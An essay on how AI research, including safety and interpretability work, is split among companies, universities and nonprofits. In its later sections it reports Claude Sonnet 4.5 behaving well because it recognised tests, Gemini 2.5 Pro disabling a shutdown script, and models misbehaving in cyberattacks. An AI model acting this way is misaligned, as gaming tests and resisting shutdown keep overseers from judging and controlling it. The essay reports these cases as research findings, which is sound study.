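In machine learning, large companies seemed to be returning to science. Their share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning rose from 10 percent in 2004 to 30 percent in 2016, according to figures Arora and colleagues cite in the 2023 paper. The 2019 chapter attributes this return to much the same advantages that Bell Labs had. Google had 300 million labelled images when Stanford's ImageNet, a leading public collection, had about 1 million, so Google's researchers could test whether much more data improved image recognition. They found that it did. The paper on Google's new translation system had 31 authors,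 and the company's engineers could adapt its own chips to the researchers' programs.

These companies also had a reason to publish, because a firm with millions of users and plenty of data can profit from progress in the whole field, even when others make the next discovery. But Arora and colleagues doubted that the revival would last. They expected easy gains, such as better advertising auctions, to temporarily hide how hard it is to manage long-term research inside a profit-seeking company.

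Companies have since become less prominent at the leading conferences. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined notably. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a smaller fall using a different measure. The share of papers at ten conferences that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

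Companies can publish more papers even as their share falls, because the field has grown so quickly. The five conferences studied by Coakley and colleagues published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted papers posted to the AI section of the preprint server arXiv. Papers written only by industry researchers rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, and those written jointly with academics rose from 2,528 to 7,441. Among papers whose authors' employers they could identify, the combined share of these two groups fell from about 38 to 35 percent. But they also checked samples of the unidentified papers by hand, and applying those results to the rest gives about 35 percent in 2021 and 36 percent in 2025. This evidence suggests that companies' share of papers has stayed about the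 same on arXiv while falling at the field's most selective conferences.

The drop seems sharper among the most influential papers. *Research and Development* (2026), part of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the AI Index, reports that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and only 6 of those of 2024. The fall is partly due to classification, since papers written jointly by companies and universities are counted separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, more than the total for industry, so at least one must have been a joint paper.

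Start-ups publish much less. In July 2026 the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and co-workers posted a preprint on the 317 private AI companies that had been valued at over $1 billion. According to Celina Zhao's news report in *Science*, quoted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, more than half of the companies had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their researchers as first or last author. The 317 companies together accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40 percent of the group's citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had been first or last author on five or more papers. The study leaves out listed companies such as Google and Meta, so it offers little evidence about the firms behind the earlier revival.

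Zhao's interviews suggest that companies hold back from publishing research because rivals can benefit from it without paying. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, pointed out that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and patented parts of it, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubted that anybody was paying Google for it.

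### Publishing less or researching less?

Secrecy could explain some of the missing papers, as it could at the older laboratories. After ChatGPT's release, leading AI firms asked employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

It is harder to find out whether companies also do less basic research. They built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and the computing power used for training is still rising, but these figures could rise while basic research shrank, because much of the work of building a model for sale is development. Roughly Daily mentions a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had dismantled the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes. That is a sign of a real cut, but one team is too little evidence about a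 whole company, let alone an industry. Numbers of research staff, like those that revealed the decline at General Electric, would be much better evidence.

Counting papers also misses much of what companies release. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Zhao that firms now announce much of their work in blog posts and technical reports, which the study of start-ups did not count. Gnewuch and Ruas also suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own publishing channels. Ghosh argues that the form of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) for others to check the work and build on it.

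Companies document their conference papers fairly well but disclose much less about their products. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have more often than not documented their code, data and methods at higher rates than purely academic papers. But of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. Outsiders who want to study how such a model came to behave as it does therefore lack some of the most basic facts about it.

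## Evidence on AI safety research in companies, universities and nonprofits

AI companies publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With a language model's help, the study identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. Safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', with credit for joint papers split by the number of authors from each institution.

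Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for AI safety research than any of the six universities. These totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The dataset left out about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, compared with 17,709 citations for all the OpenAI papers it included. The companies' lead is therefore probably larger than the figures show.

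The companies wrote mostly about alignment (making a model behave as intended) and testing, usually before release. To find research on risks in everyday use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar topics. Only 4 percent of company papers matched, which Strauss and colleagues call severe neglect, but only 6 percent of university papers matched, and a keyword search is a crude test.

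The companies published 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53. The companies published 24 on hallucinations and other errors, nearly as many as the universities' 28, despite publishing less than half as many papers overall. Reducing errors makes a product better, while reducing misinformation mainly benefits people who don't pay for the product. The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if companies favour research whose benefits they can keep.

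The only newer count is for one company, and it covers posts rather than papers. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment, 35 on interpretability and 30 on societal impacts. On its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic also offers a dataset for independent research on how people use its model Claude. This partly addresses Strauss and colleagues' complaint that only the companies can see how their systems behave in use.

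Whether research concerns a model before or after release is a poor guide to how long it will take to produce useful results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses categories that are a somewhat better guide. It found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were on better ways of using human feedback in training, and 24 percent were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the computations inside a neural network mean. The paper classified none as work on preventing harm from interactions between AI systems or on limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do.

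Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each approach could help a company by improving its reputation, making it easier to comply with regulation or making its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three. Researchers originally developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. But the same category includes debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate is still too undeveloped to improve current products. The 39 percent therefore includes both commercially useful work and long-horizon research.

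Delaney and colleagues expected three approaches to progress slowly without outside support: the safety of interacting AI systems, safety by design, and "model organisms". Safety by design includes building a system with a formal proof of how it will behave. Model organisms are simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers can use to test remedies.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on a forum, where Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind objected that it had missed about half of his team's interpretability work. A co-author replied that they had checked the categories by hand, and that the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. Adding all seven papers and posts that Conmy listed would raise interpretability's share from 24 to about 30 percent. The search could also have missed papers in the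 categories where it found none, so those categories may contain a few papers.

Interpretability made up about a quarter of the papers, even though it had no obvious route to revenue and rivals could read the results. This counts against the expectation that companies avoid long-horizon research, and what has happened to interpretability since is a useful further test of that expectation.

### Interpretability turns to nearer problems

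Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why the team changed course. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a task on today's models that can stand in for it, and measures progress on that task. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if there are no signs of progress.

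Part of the reason was disappointing scientific results. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler components that people might be able to interpret. Researchers got better at reconstructing the original activity from the components, but it was unclear how this improvement was useful. The team also predicted that detectors built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

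Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but has shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

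This affects long-horizon research much as the retreat of the corporate laboratories did, but the motives are less similar. IBM steered its scientists towards products, whereas these two teams turned towards more immediate safety problems, and Nanda and colleagues distinguish their approach from applied work on today's uses, such as monitoring for near-term misuse. Their negative results are a good reason to change course whatever the company wants. It is harder to tell how much working at a company contributed, since researchers whose employer keeps releasing models will naturally find the next release's problems urgent.

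Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that researchers working to short deadlines may miss some of them. They disagree among themselves about how much this matters. They want part of the field to keep exploring, but think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. One commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small steps.

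*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, warns that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on a practical task, researchers will keep the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This would matter less if other organisations took up the work the companies had left.

### Who can publish what

People who worked at OpenAI say it was once a good place for research without a commercial purpose. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there from 2018 to 2023, told the AI publication Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" even as the commercial side was starting up, but he suspected that this would be harder now. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022.

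An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances rather than the quality of the research. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never be published. If so, counting the papers a company blocks would miss most of the damage. A few accounts from one company can't show what the whole industry does, but they are consistent with Semafor's earlier report that leading AI firms had told employees to keep results secret.

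Academics have more freedom to choose their subjects, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says they have no shortage of students interested in safety. But academics lack money and equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that many researchers think they need to work in industry to study the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics.

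Access also matters less in some fields. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability research may suit universities particularly well, because it does not require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. Universities could therefore plausibly take it over as the companies turn to shorter-term problems.

However, academic freedom doesn't guarantee that researchers will pursue long-term questions. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that peer review would force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that universities provide better mentoring. One critic answered that the pressure to publish favours work on current systems and questions that can be solved quickly. Another feared that a university given money for a chair in AI safety would spend it on its professors' existing work and relabel that work "AI safety" in the press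 release. That critic thought it safer to fund a particular project by a particular professor.

Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine academic freedom with the speed of a company. Most organisations in the field depend on a small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. The largest donor may be Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. If one foundation changed its mind, many projects could end at once.

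Relying on the same donors and social circles can also narrow the research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Transformer also cites researchers who warn that the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. A small group of like-minded authors writes most of the papers, and they may see what they expect.

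### Where researchers should work

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) argued for expanding the nonprofit sector. Based on impressions from hiring rounds, Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have been unable to work on safety at all. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research and called the piece biased.

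Critics said the field was short of good research plans and experienced mentors, not organisations. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and can begin by extending other people's work. This is reasonable, but more nonprofits with the same donors would still depend on those donors' decisions. Hobbhahn suggested venture capital as another source of funding, but acknowledged that investors would eventually require a product, which would bring back the pressure that researchers had left companies to avoid.

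Nonprofit status can also fail to protect a mission. Hobbhahn notes that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the biggest contributors to the race for more capable AI.

People disagree more about whether safety researchers should join AI companies. Opponents argue that a company will use any safety research that makes its models more capable, as happened with human feedback, and may prevent departing employees from taking their other research with them. Supporters reply that companies have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues, and that some jobs there address the most serious risks directly. They also say employees can sometimes influence a company's safety policies. Opponents doubt that a new recruit would have much influence, since so many safety-minded people have already left OpenAI.

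For long-horizon research, it matters more whether a company will let someone keep working on the same problem for years. The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggest that nobody should count on this, even where researchers help decide.

### Getting outsiders in

Some safety research does need access to a model's internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests fell unexpectedly to zero. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Lindsey and colleagues subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity and reran the tests, the model misbehaved roughly 8 percent of the time. An outsider who could only send the model prompts could not have run this experiment.

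A second study needed much less access. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that confusion about which instruction took priority was the cause. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. Outsiders can do much of this sort of research if the company lets them see the reasoning.

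But research that takes years needs funding as well as access. *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) proposes a way to provide that funding, though not with AI safety in mind. About ten companies would each host a laboratory, which Tsao calls a "Bell Labs X". Government agencies or philanthropies would give each laboratory about $100 million a year, and the host would add $20 million. After about ten years, judges would compare the laboratories' contributions to public science, ignoring any benefit to the hosts, and renew only the best seven or eight.

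A laboratory of this kind inside an AI company could give long-horizon researchers access to models and protect them from product deadlines. One laboratory would cost its funders about as much each year as Coefficient Giving has recently spent on the whole field. Ten years is also a long time in AI to wait before judging the laboratory's work. The company would still control the models and might want to review papers, so the funders would need to settle access and publication rights before paying.

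### Does the history of corporate science apply?

The studies of safety research described here do not draw on the work of Arora and colleagues, so any comparison is again an inference. The comparison is easiest to judge by considering each proposed cause of the corporate retreat from basic research in turn.

Spillovers to rivals discouraged the older companies from doing research, and they should discourage AI companies too when a safety method also makes models more capable. Delaney and colleagues give this as a reason companies might not publish. But a company can also want its rivals to adopt a safety method, because a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were also each founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks. The large share of published interpretability research is hard to explain if companies see spillovers only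 as a loss.

Nelson's argument about narrow firms fits AI companies less well than it first seems to. They sell few kinds of product, but customers use the same model for many purposes, so a discovery about how models work could be valuable in all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that businesses keep AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could open those markets. Safety research can also shape the product directly. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page says its alignment team develops Claude's persona. Nelson's argument applies better to safety by design, which might require a different kind of system from the one a company already sells.

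The older companies could cut research partly because they could buy inventions from universities and start-ups. There is little sign so far that AI companies are replacing their safety teams with outside suppliers, but they do hire people from outside institutions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from the field's main donor to a job helping to design Claude's character. Donors also pay for much of the training of new safety researchers. This resembles Arora and colleagues' finding that companies benefit more from the people universities train than from the papers universities publish. The danger is that companies will hire the people who would otherwise have done long-horizon research elsewhere.

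Investor pressure may soon increase. By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed the registration document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Yet OpenAI tightened its control over publications while still privately held, and private European firms, like listed ones, had also cut back on publishing papers. Competition seems to be enough to shorten a company's horizon, so keeping an AI company private would offer limited protection.

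Absorptive capacity, a company's ability to use outside research, is a reason to do research in-house, and Lindsey's account suggests that the need for in-house experts is growing as models become harder to monitor. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep their safety teams, but a weaker one to expect those teams to pursue questions that will take a decade, because a company can learn to use outside research by working on shorter-term problems.

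The biggest difference from the past may be who does the research. Bell Labs needed hundreds of scientists, and a university could compete by hiring good ones. If AI systems do much of the work, access to the strongest models and enough computing power will matter more, and AI companies control both. Research that now looks likely to take ten years might also take far less time, which would make companies more willing to fund it. But they would still have to choose between using those systems for safety and using them to build the next model.
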